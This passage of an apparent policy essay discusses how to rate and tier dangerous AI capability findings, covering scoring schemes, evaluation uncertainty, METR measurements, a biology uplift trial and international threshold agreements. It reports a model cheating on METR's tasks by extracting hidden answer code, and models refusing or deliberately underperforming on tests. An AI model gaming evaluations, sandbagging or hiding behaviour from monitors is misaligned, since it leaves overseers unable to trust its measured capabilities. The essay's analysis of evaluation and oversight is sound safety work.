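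The draft still rates flaws rather than capabilities, so a chatbot that works as intended but can teach people to make a weapon has no flaw for CERT/CC's analysts to rate. CERT/CC did not publish a test of the tree with the draft.

CERT/CC's *AIVSS Agentic Impact Level* says analysts should rate an agent's autonomy once for the whole system, and again periodically or after significant changes, instead of once per flaw. Analysts of capabilities could do the same for access and protection of the weights. For each new finding about a model, they would then need to assess only who gains, how much harm could follow and whether the filters for that kind of harm work.

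*AI/LLM Triage* (2025), a decision tree in an unofficial software package, has questions about exploitation, the user's role and the type of attack. Most of its outcomes are specific actions, such as retraining the model or cleaning up prompts before the model reads them, which helps whoever has to respond. But it has no question about harm. If attackers are actively hijacking an application with hidden instructions, the outcome is to fine-tune its guardrails, at medium priority, whether the application books restaurant tables or controls medical equipment. The "immediate action" outcome also requires active exploitation. The package comes with no reported test.

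### Would a points score be better?

OWASP, a software security organisation, has a points score for AI agents that is also called AIVSS. Spektion gives a worked example for a flaw with a CVSS severity of 6.0. The agent's capabilities score 7 out of 10, a proof of concept exists (a multiplier of 0.97) and some mitigations are in place (0.83):

(6.0 + (10 − 6.0) × 0.70 × 0.97) × 0.83 ≈ 7.2

The score of 7.2 counts as "high". As with CVSS, people can't decide what to do from the number alone. The formula also starts from the severity of a software flaw, which a capability doesn't have.

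A points score designed for capabilities could fix the second problem, but it would have others. If it averaged ratings of harm, uplift and exposure from 0 to 10, a public model that adds nothing to an existing danger of mass death would score 10, 0 and 10, for an average of 6.7. A model with scores of 7, 7 and 6 would have the same average, although restricting it would do far more good. Multiplying the scores would give the first model a zero, but the products would mean little unless the scores were real estimates of harm and probability, and using those would amount to doing the break-even calculation.

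*CORTEX* (2025) shows another limit of scores built on past events. It sorts more than 1,200 AI incidents into 29 groups of vulnerabilities and uses these groups as the input to a composite risk score. The score is therefore based on real failures, but these don't include dangerous capabilities that have never caused an incident.

Points have some advantages. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024) criticises SSVC because its qualitative answers are open to subjective interpretation and the lack of a number makes it hard to combine with existing risk systems. The numerical severity bands make the answers about harm less subjective, but not those about uplift. A number would also help a coordinator who has 30 findings in Attend and staff for ten. The coordinator could sort the findings by severity band and then by expected date of wider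 access, without changing any finding's tier.

### Would expert judgement be better?

The closest thing to a published severity scale for AI capabilities comes from RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. Their researchers identified 1,131 AI-enabled biological tools in eight categories, such as protein engineering and viral vector design, and selected 57 of the most advanced. According to Zakaria, they rated each tool on its misuse-relevant capabilities and on its maturity and availability, then used the ratings to give it one of three labels.

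| Label | Tools | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended action ("Red") | 13 | 23% |
| Consider action ("Amber") | 15 | 26% |
| No immediate action required | 29 | 51% |

RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* uses Red for tools of high concern and Amber for tools that need case-by-case follow-up. Like the illustrative tree, the index combines what a tool can do with how easily people can get it. A tool can receive the top label even if no one has misused it.

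At least eight of the 13 tools in the top group (over 60%) are open source. Their developers can no longer restrict them effectively, which leaves most of the useful action to defenders. The labels don't specify who should act or by when. Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues note in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the index doesn't disclose which tools it assessed. Secrecy may keep the list from guiding attackers, but DNA synthesis firms can't prepare for tools they haven't been told about.

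RAND describes existing assessments as mostly static, and is building an observatory to track new tools continuously. A language model will help screen the tools before experts review the priority ones. RAND will publish summaries and share the details with trusted governments. It also plans a calculator that developers can use to estimate their own tool's risk, though the result won't certify that the tool is safe.

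Experts can also skip labels and estimate the risk directly. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses a model with six parameters, including the number of groups with the resources and intent to attack, their chances of success, the likelihood of an epidemic and the number of deaths. The estimates draw on case studies, comparable events in other fields, a forecasting survey and interviews with biologists. This approach is far more informative than three quick answers, and experts can notice dangers that no question covers. But it's slow, and a developer can't predict what a panel will decide, which was also a problem with the order to suspend Fable 5.

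Experts should therefore set the questions and the table, and use studies like GovAI's to revise them once or twice a year. Analysts can then apply the tree to individual findings within hours. When a finding seems too dangerous for its tier, an expert should be able to raise the tier at once and give a written reason, which the designers can use to improve the next version.

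## Assigning a tier when the evidence is uncertain

Using the illustrative tree requires knowing who gains from a model and how much harm they could do. Testers usually have only a test result that could mean several things, and someone has to choose a tier before they can run a better test.

### What passing or failing a test shows

A model that passes a well-run test can do the task under the test's conditions but may still fail outside them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes this gap for the company's three cyber tests. Capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model hacks a system to retrieve hidden text, cover only attack paths that someone scripted in advance. CVE-Bench covers only web applications. In Cyber Range, the model attacks an emulated network where nobody is trying to detect or stop it. OpenAI therefore treats excellent results on all three as necessary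 for a High rating but not as proof.

Tidy tests can also overstate how well a model handles ordinary work. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, in October 2026 the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of its research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from company data of this kind that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. That is a good reason to discount test scores when judging automated research, but a weaker one when judging hacking, because an attacker can try many targets and may need only one success. A tool that works 35% of the time has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts.

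Failures are harder to interpret, partly because the testers may not have tried hard enough. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a puzzle benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, with standard software around it and 99.9% with more specialised software. Testers who used only the standard software would have badly underestimated the model, and a well-funded attacker might use something more specialised.

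A model may also refuse a task, or recognise the test and deliberately underperform. OpenAI counts refusals as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. On one biology test, GPT-5.2-thinking refused or gave a deliberately safe answer 30% of the time, which made it look less capable than it was. Testers can't make the same correction for deliberate underperformance, because they may not notice it.

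Some tests have run short of hard tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) wrote that even its enlarged set had relatively few tasks that the newest models couldn't complete. When a model completes nearly every task, testers know that its ability is near or above the top of the scale, but not how far above. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were also getting harder to measure. By then METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of them, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful.

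### Three measurements of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes half the time. METR (2026) tried to measure it for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, but the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated.

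| How METR scored cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given, as this is far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. Counting cheating as failure could underestimate the model's ability, since it might have solved some tasks honestly if the loopholes had been closed. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do, although finding loopholes is a useful skill for a hacker.

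The illustrative tree covers misuse by people and has no question about automated research, but the ladder's tiers still apply. The 11.3-hour figure supports Track, because it is roughly on par with that of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. The 270-hour figure would support Attend, because a developer whose model could do nearly seven working weeks of expert work unaided should be securing its weights and improving its monitoring. The middle estimate is too uncertain to support any tier.

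METR turned to benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and to the long-term trend, which suggested that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. METR therefore did not believe the model had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. This evidence favours Track, but some of it came from the developer, and no one can tell from a trend which model will break it. It would have been reasonable to place the model in Attend until METR could repeat the test with the loopholes closed.

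### A biology trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured uplift directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had 39 four-hour sessions to work alone on five tasks that together model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned half to use only the internet and half to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety filters.

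The main outcome was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) did so, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

The trial was less informative than its size suggests, because almost all participants failed. Forecasters had expected 27% to succeed with AI and 12% without it. If the models had doubled the odds of success, raising completion from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

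Other results suggest that the models helped a little. With AI, 68.8% of participants succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% without it. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

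The trial supports Track for these models and these users. The tree assigns a higher tier only if a group completes the hardest steps much more often with the model, and the participants did not. Even the top of the range is far below the 11-fold increase needed to reach the invented risk limit in the earlier example.

The result is weak evidence about other models and users. Participants had GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks, and developers have released much stronger models since. Trained biologists might have gained more, because they can recognise a wrong answer. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to analyse, so more skilful users might have got more help. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. A developer with a new model in late 2026 can't use this result to justify assigning the model to Track.

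### Rules for a doubtful finding

A developer could wait for proof before acting. This avoids disrupting users because of false alarms, but proof may arrive too late. For some capabilities, the only conclusive proof would be an attack, and even a trial can take months to report. The biology trial ended on 22 August 2025, and the paper is dated 18 February 2026, almost six months later.

The opposite rule is to act whenever testers can't rule a capability out. This protects people when a test misses something. But testers can never rule out a capability completely, and even coming close will get harder as models improve. Every new model could end up in the top tier, and then the coordinator couldn't tell which finding to deal with first.

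A compromise is a provisional tier that lapses after perhaps 60 days unless further tests confirm the finding. The deadline gives somebody a reason to run those tests. As in the ladder, though, only defenders' emergency work should end on a fixed date. The restrictions on the model should stay until outside testers have run an agreed test and found that the model lacks the capability.

Analysts could combine these rules by going through the tree twice, first with the answers they think most likely, then with the most dangerous answers for which they have specific evidence. If both routes lead to the same tier, the uncertainty doesn't affect the result and they can assign that tier. If the tiers differ, the finding goes provisionally into Attend and the coordinator sets a date for a test to settle which is right, perhaps within 14 days if the model is already public. A finding would go into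 Act only if the most likely answers lead there. But nobody should publish a model's weights while the dangerous answers remain plausible.

This fits the break-even rule, in which doubt about a capability lowers the probability of harm. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a capability and, if it does, a 1% chance that someone uses it to do $100 billion of harm. The overall probability of that harm is 0.2%. In the earlier example, this probability justified a $1 million warning but not a $500 million delay, so the finding belonged in the Attend tier.

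### OpenAI's precautionary ratings

OpenAI has repeatedly treated models as High when it couldn't rule out a dangerous capability. In July 2025, it treated ChatGPT agent as High for biological and chemical risks, without definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's Boaz Barak said that releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible" (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI gave its GPT-5 reasoning model the same precautionary rating, and by February 2026 it was routinely treating its recent models as High in biology.

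OpenAI moved more gradually in cybersecurity. In November 2025 it rated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High but expected models to cross the threshold soon. It also kept the next model, GPT-5.2-Codex, below High because the model was not consistent enough. GPT-5.3-Codex then became the first to pass all three of OpenAI's "canary thresholds", test scores that indicate a model may have High capability. It improved only slightly on its predecessor, scoring 90% on CVE-Bench compared with 87%, and the two matched on capture-the-flag challenges.

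Any threshold will sometimes separate two similar models, so this isn't a serious objection to the rating, but it does suggest that the first measures above a threshold should be mild. OpenAI's were fairly mild for most users. Its *Cyber Safety* says that automated monitors send high-risk requests to a less capable model, and that the company expected this to affect very little traffic.

OpenAI's public message was less clear. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-5.3-Codex "hits" High, while the company said it had no definitive evidence that the model could fully automate cyberattacks (Fortune, 2026). A separate label for provisional ratings would have avoided this confusion.

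Opinions differ on the precautionary approach. NTI's *Risky Business* praised OpenAI for classifying ChatGPT agent as High before it had definitive evidence. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent* was more critical. It said the agent performed much like earlier models such as o3, which OpenAI had not rated High. If so, OpenAI had either rated o3 too low or become more cautious without finding a new ability. It also called OpenAI's security standard so weak and vague that a claim to have met it was "basically unfalsifiable from the outside". This second criticism is more damaging, because a high rating protects nobody if the company doesn't carry out the measures that come with it.

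Others might object that OpenAI was too cautious, since a novice could find the same information with a search engine. The biology trial gives this objection some support, but it was still running when OpenAI decided in July 2025. A precaution can be sensible even if the danger later turns out to be small. But OpenAI didn't state a test that would confirm or end its biology rating. It came closer with Astra, which it first said might be Critical and then confirmed as Critical after further evaluations.

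### The safety margin between tests

A model can cross a threshold between one test and the next, so the alarm has to go off early. According to Newsroom America, METR's original chart showed the length of tasks that leading models could complete doubling every four months. If an ability doubles every *d* months and tests are *g* months apart, it can grow between tests by a factor of 2^(g/d). For tests six months apart:

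2^(6/4) = 2^1.5 ≈ 2.8

Suppose a developer sets an action threshold at a time horizon of 40 hours. If time horizons could grow by a factor of 2.8 in the six months between tests, the alarm should be set at 40 / 2.8, or about 14 hours. A model that measures 15 hours would set it off, even though it is well below the threshold, because its successors could pass 40 hours before the next test.

Safeguards also take time to build. The ladder gives developers 120 days in Attend, and the ability could double again in that time, so preparations should start at about 7 hours.

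| Time between tests | Possible growth between tests | Alarm for a 40-hour threshold | Alarm if safeguards take four more months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2-fold | 34 hours | 17 hours |
| 3 months | 1.7-fold | 24 hours | 12 hours |
| 6 months | 2.8-fold | 14 hours | 7 hours |
| 12 months | 8-fold | 5 hours | 2.5 hours |

More frequent tests allow a higher alarm level, so fewer harmless models set it off. But even daily tests couldn't raise the last column above 20 hours, because the safeguards would still take four months to build. A developer that wants fewer false alarms might do better to build its safeguards faster.

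The calculation assumes that the measurement is accurate and growth is steady. The margin should be wider to allow for measurement error, and the cautious choice is to use the top of the confidence interval. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's standard method put the top of that interval at 40 hours, so the model would already have reached the threshold in this example.

Growth may also speed up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If a doubling time of four months fell to two, an ability could grow 8-fold between tests six months apart. An ability could also jump suddenly, as when Anthropic's models went from two working Firefox exploits to 181. A margin based on a trend would not cover a jump that large, so developers should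 also test before each major release.

Outside testers may not keep to a schedule. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that, because of limited capacity, METR may measure a model well after its release or not at all. Tests should also cover models that a company uses only internally, which may be more capable than any it has released.

### Small gains that add up

If five successive models each improve on the last by 15%, the ability being tested doubles, although no single step looks alarming. Testers who compare each model only with its predecessor could approve all five.

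METR's review of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows why such comparisons are tempting. METR had already found that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to pose certain risks, and it judged the new model a "low-risk incremental improvement". It also measured the model's time horizon at about 2 hours 42 minutes, so it wasn't relying on the comparison alone. By June 2026, METR's standard estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about four times as long, though METR had enlarged its set of tasks. Testers can treat a new model as an incremental step once or twice, but eventually they need to assess the combined effect of those steps.

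Estimates of how much faster Anthropic was making progress rose in small steps too. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz traces them from at least 1.5 times in the report on Claude Opus 5.5 to about 1.7 in a later report and 1.9 in METR's investigation. Part of the last increase came from adding data on unreleased models, so it wasn't all new progress. But anyone waiting for a dramatic jump would have missed how close the company was to its threshold of 2.

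To catch gains like these, analysts should reassess a finding in four situations:

- A new model is 50% better than the last one that testers assessed in full, however many releases came between them.
- The developer adds a major tool, retrains the model for a new purpose or plans to widen access.
- Someone misuses the model, or a safeguard fails.
- Six months have passed since the last full assessment.

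The 50% figure is illustrative and should be lower for abilities with a high potential for harm. Developers can build some of these checks into existing procedures, such as the safety reviews that OpenAI holds between stages.

### Who should check a finding

The developer knows its model best, but it may lose money if a worrying finding is confirmed. Someone else should repeat the test, and they need good access to the model and the freedom to report what they find. Outside testers have rarely had both in recent evaluations.

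For its September 2026 review of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) tested the model over 10 business days using five tasks. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on the final text. METR said the work was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies.

METR's investigation at Anthropic that autumn went much deeper. According to Infobae, it lasted from 12 August to 29 October and let METR interview staff and see information about training and computing power, as well as results from unreleased models. But Anthropic could redact confidential information, and METR said the company removed most of the evidence it considered most useful, so the public has to rely on METR's judgement. In the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, OpenAI had a similar right to block conclusions based on private information. METR said OpenAI's review had not changed its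 conclusions, but warned the public against treating the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

Companies have good reasons to keep some details secret, especially instructions for an attack, but much less reason to withhold them from the coordinator. An outside evaluator should therefore be free to send its full findings to the coordinator without the developer's approval, and to publish a redacted version. O'Brien and colleagues recommended funding the US AI Safety Institute so that agencies could run evaluations themselves or audit those run by companies. This would help most with biological and military risks, where the agencies may have information that private evaluators lack.

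A two-week evaluation fits the ladder's 14-day deadline for verifying a finding in Attend, but a trial like Hong and colleagues' takes too long, so it is mainly useful for revising the questions and thresholds afterwards.

### What should move a finding down

Analysts can conclude that a model has a capability from one convincing demonstration, but they can rarely rule a capability out after one failed test. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance that a model doubles a novice's odds of success. They run a trial with a 36% chance of detecting such an effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm, and see no significant difference. They should lower their estimate only to about 40%. If the trial had a 90% chance of detecting the effect, the same result would lower it to about 10%.

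Before a model's failure on a test counts towards a lower tier, testers should therefore show that the test would probably have detected the capability. They should have used a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, given it the best available tools and checked for signs that it was holding back. A second team should then reproduce the result. If the model does have the capability, the developer can still step down a tier once outside testers confirm that its safeguards work, as the ladder allows.

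Better behaviour is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. If a later model showed far fewer problems, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. Ordinary pre-release testing can't show whether it had, because testers would need deep access to the company's internal systems. A clean record should lower the tier only if testers have shown that their monitoring would have caught the behaviour, for example by planting known violations and checking that the monitoring detects them.

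## Agreeing on thresholds across governments and developers

The tree and the ladder can work across companies and borders only if the parties accept the same definitions. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU said they would identify thresholds at which the risk from an advanced AI model would be severe without suitable safeguards. According to the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), they hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) noted that China attended the session but did not join the agreement.

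The ministers named two kinds of capability that could pose severe risks: giving non-state groups meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for example through deception or by replicating without permission. They did not mention cyberattacks, so the Mythos Preview finding would have matched neither.

Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu.ai, made a separate promise to each publish a framework explaining when severe risks would be "deemed intolerable", according to the UK government's press release. If a company couldn't keep a model's risks below that level, it would not develop or deploy the model. Companies would take advice from their home governments but set their own thresholds. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

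Many of the companies published their own frameworks, which is why their tiers differ so much. The governments did not produce the shared thresholds. As of December 2026, the leading developers and their governments have not agreed on any capability threshold, let alone on how to respond when a model reaches one.

### What came after Seoul

The French summit in February 2025 produced a general statement with no thresholds, and the US and the UK declined to sign it. The next summit, in New Delhi a year later, focused on spreading the benefits of AI.

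Scientific cooperation went further. In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), ten countries and the EU affirmed the importance of working together on AI safety science, and an international network of AI safety institutes followed. Its members ran their first joint test in late 2024 on Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta that every institute could run for itself. They tested general knowledge, false statements and performance in several languages, and later moved on to AI agents. This work helps different institutes get the same measurement from the same model, but it doesn't settle how anyone should respond to the result.

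Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. A developer could then learn quickly of a competitor's finding, but it would still apply its own response tiers.

The EU's Code of Practice came closest to a negotiated standard. Independent experts wrote it over about nine months, with comments from nearly 1,000 participants, and published it in July 2025. It lists four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. So a large and varied group can agree on a list of dangers within a year, but the Code leaves each signatory to set its own tiers. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter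 on safety and security.

Scientists have proposed more definite limits, usually called red lines. In March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers in the International Dialogues on AI Safety published a statement in Beijing. It said that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, or to carry out autonomous cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses. It also ruled out systems that substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, that seek undue power, or that consistently mislead their designers about any of this.

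The statement is valuable because researchers from rival countries signed it and because several of its red lines concern what a system can do rather than what it has already done. But "substantially" and "serious" leave as much room for argument as "high" did in the example of 10 or 1,000 deaths. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people and over 70 organisations asked governments to agree on red lines, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. They left governments to choose the lines, and with less than a month until the deadline, governments have not done so.

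### Promises made in late 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and deployment, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The companies will also meet regularly to set standards, but the accord creates no legal duties.

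The accord covers whether a company's controls work, but not how dangerous a model must be before the company restricts it. Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. Two companies could therefore get the same test result, respond in opposite ways and both pass their audits. The accord's regular meetings are its most promising part, since the companies could use them to write shared definitions.

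Six governments and ten companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They agreed to follow common technical standards, and the companies promised early warnings and some independent testing. They also promised to shut systems down when things go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the US, China, Google and Meta have not signed, and that it is unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments. A promise to shut a system down is much stronger than a promise to hold meetings, but without a definition of "wrong", whoever runs the system decides when to do so.

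OpenAI has since proposed thresholds for the whole industry. Under its plan of 30 November, developers would have to show that their safeguards are good enough before building more powerful systems, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first threshold would concern whether a developer can reliably monitor its model. To compare models, OpenAI suggests using several tests, including perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A model that typically gives the correct piece a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a model that predicts better has a lower perplexity.

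Perplexity is easy to measure and changes smoothly, so it could give early warning of general progress. Companies could compare their figures only if they used the same text and allowed for differences in how their models divide it into pieces. More importantly, a model's perplexity doesn't show whether it can break into a power grid. Perplexity would work best as a way to decide which models need closer testing, which is how the EU's law uses training compute.

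Britain wants to use the G20, which includes both the US and China, to seek international agreement on a limit to acceptable AI risk rather than a halt to development. Al Bayan's *العالم أمام نقطة تحول.. بريطانيا تسعى لكبح تطور الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, plans to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Charter", which would cover human intervention when systems go wrong, reporting of risks and incidents, independent testing, and limits on misuse. The charter is so far only a British proposal, though the AI Security Institute intends to publish draft safety standards for discussion at the G20 meeting in Miami.

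### Washington and Beijing

In September 2026 the US and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for contacting each other about incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The quoted passages are nearly identical, except that the White House wrote "super intelligence" where the Chinese State Council wrote "AI". That difference is probably harmless. It matters more that neither passage defines an "incident", because officials need that definition to know when to use the channel.

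Before the two presidents met again in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the meeting, Trump announced that he and Xi Jinping would create "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of their content or of when the two sides would negotiate them. China's Global Times reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control.

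The most definite result was an understanding that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, as Bessent described it in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The rule covers how armed forces use AI, regardless of the AI's capabilities. The governments still have to decide which actions are "major" and how much human involvement is enough, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

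### Four questions that oblige a country to report

States have agreed on thresholds for other dangers. The International Health Regulations, which the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted in 2005, require governments to report certain disease outbreaks and other health emergencies. Annex 2 of the regulations gives national officials four questions:

1. Is the public health impact of the event serious?
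2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

If at least two answers are yes, the country must notify the WHO within 24 hours of its assessment. Of the 16 possible sets of answers, 11 lead to notification. Countries must report a few diseases whatever the answers. For instance, they must always report even a single case of smallpox.

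In *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?* (2011), Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues tested how consistently officials used the questions. They sent ten invented events to the national offices responsible for these reports, and about three-quarters of the 193 offices replied. A panel of experts judged the same events separately.

For a typical event that the panel considered notifiable, 82% of the offices agreed, but for a typical event that it did not, only 51% agreed and nearly half would have reported it. The offices were split almost evenly on four of the ten events. Haustein and colleagues recommended more guidance, more specific criteria and clearer definitions.

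Over-reporting is better than under-reporting when a report has few downsides, but a coordinator for AI could soon have more reports than it can read. The test also left out politics, because reporting an invented outbreak can't hurt a country's tourism. In November 2021 South Africa promptly reported the omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus, and within days other countries had banned flights from the region. Officials who remember this have a reason to answer the four questions less candidly next time.

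A government can also fail to report, so the WHO can act on information from other sources and ask the country to confirm it. It did this at the start of January 2020, after its staff found a notice about pneumonia cases on the website of Wuhan's health commission. An AI coordinator should have the same right to ask a developer about a finding from an outside researcher or an employee.

The threshold requires a country only to report, which is probably a large part of why so many states accepted it. No government had to promise in advance to close a port or an airport. The equivalent for AI would be a common threshold for notifying the coordinator, which is one of the developer's first duties in Attend. Countries could agree on this long before they agree on when to withdraw a model.

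### The nuclear event scale

The International Atomic Energy Agency and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale in 1990. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents. Its designers intended each level to be about ten times as severe as the one below, the same spacing as the severity bands. National officials rate events by their effects on people and the environment, by the loss of barriers and controls at the site, and by how far the layers of protection failed. The third criterion lets them rate near misses, which most of the US state laws' definitions of an AI incident don't cover.

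The scale was meant to explain events to the public, and the Fukushima disaster shows why it would be a poor guide to action. Japan's regulator provisionally rated the accident at level 4 on 12 March 2011, raised it to 5 on 18 March, and raised it to 7, the top level, only on 12 April. On 12 March the government also ordered people within 20 kilometres to leave. Waiting for the final rating would have delayed that order by a month.

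The nuclear scale is a good model for describing severity, and the health regulations are a better one for deciding when to report. Neither specifies when a government should restrict a technology that has not yet hurt anyone, which is the hardest part of the problem for AI.

Both also followed disasters. The nuclear scale was introduced four years after Chernobyl, and much of the urgency behind revising the health regulations came from the 2003 SARS outbreak. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress on global AI rules may likewise become politically possible only in a crisis. If so, it is still worth drafting and testing thresholds now, because governments in a crisis will tend to adopt whatever text is ready.

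### A procedure for agreeing

The parties could reach a common standard in six steps:

1. Agree on definitions before negotiating actions. Each party should already have listed what it can do, but the joint talks should begin with what "novice", "success" and "confirmed safeguards" mean.
2. Have every party rate the same written cases alone, without knowing the others' answers.
3. Measure agreement on each question as well as on the final tier.
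4. Rewrite the questions that caused the trouble, then test the new wording on new cases, so that the raters can't just remember the last discussion.
5. Set a common minimum that every party must meet and any party may exceed.
6. Review the standard on fixed dates, perhaps every six months, and after any serious incident.

One drawback of starting with definitions is that negotiators know a definition will eventually have consequences, so a company might argue for a narrow meaning of "novice" to keep its next model out of the Act tier. Written cases make this harder to hide, because the company would have to defend its answer about a particular group of people with a particular tool. The talks also need a date for moving on to actions, because the designers of the US terrorism alerts left the actions until later and never got them.

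Suppose that three developers and two governments use the illustrative tree to rate four cases. The cases and the results are invented.

| Case | Track | Attend | Act | What the raters disagreed about | Middle rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An internal model attacks office software no better than existing tools | 5 | 0 | 0 | Nothing | Track |
| Vetted laboratories use a virus design tool with untested safeguards; thousands could die | 0 | 3 | 2 | Whether biology graduates are novices | Attend |
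| An internal model with poorly protected weights helps novices attack a power grid | 0 | 2 | 3 | Whether the damage would exceed $100 billion | Act |
| An open-weight model gives advice on a poison that could kill 50 people | 1 | 2 | 2 | Who gains from the advice, if anyone | Attend |

Five raters make ten pairs for each case. All ten pairs agree on the first case, four agree on each of the next two, and two agree on the last, which makes 20 out of 40, or 50%. After correcting for chance with Fleiss' kappa, the statistic used in the SSVC pilot, agreement is only about 0.25, so the parties should not set a common minimum yet. Two of their three disagreements are about who gains, and a clear rule on how much training someone can have and still count as a novice might resolve most of the disagreement.

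A real exercise would need more cases, perhaps 30, which would take a rater ten hours at 20 minutes each. Around half should be cases that don't warrant a report, since the health officials disagreed most on those.

The parties also need a rule for turning their ratings into a shared minimum tier. The middle rating is a reasonable compromise, because at least three of the five parties chose that tier or a stricter one. If the lowest rating counted, one lenient company could put the poison case in Track for everybody. If the highest counted, one cautious government could force everyone else into Act, and the others might leave. With a larger group, the organisers should ensure that the developers alone can't determine the middle rating.

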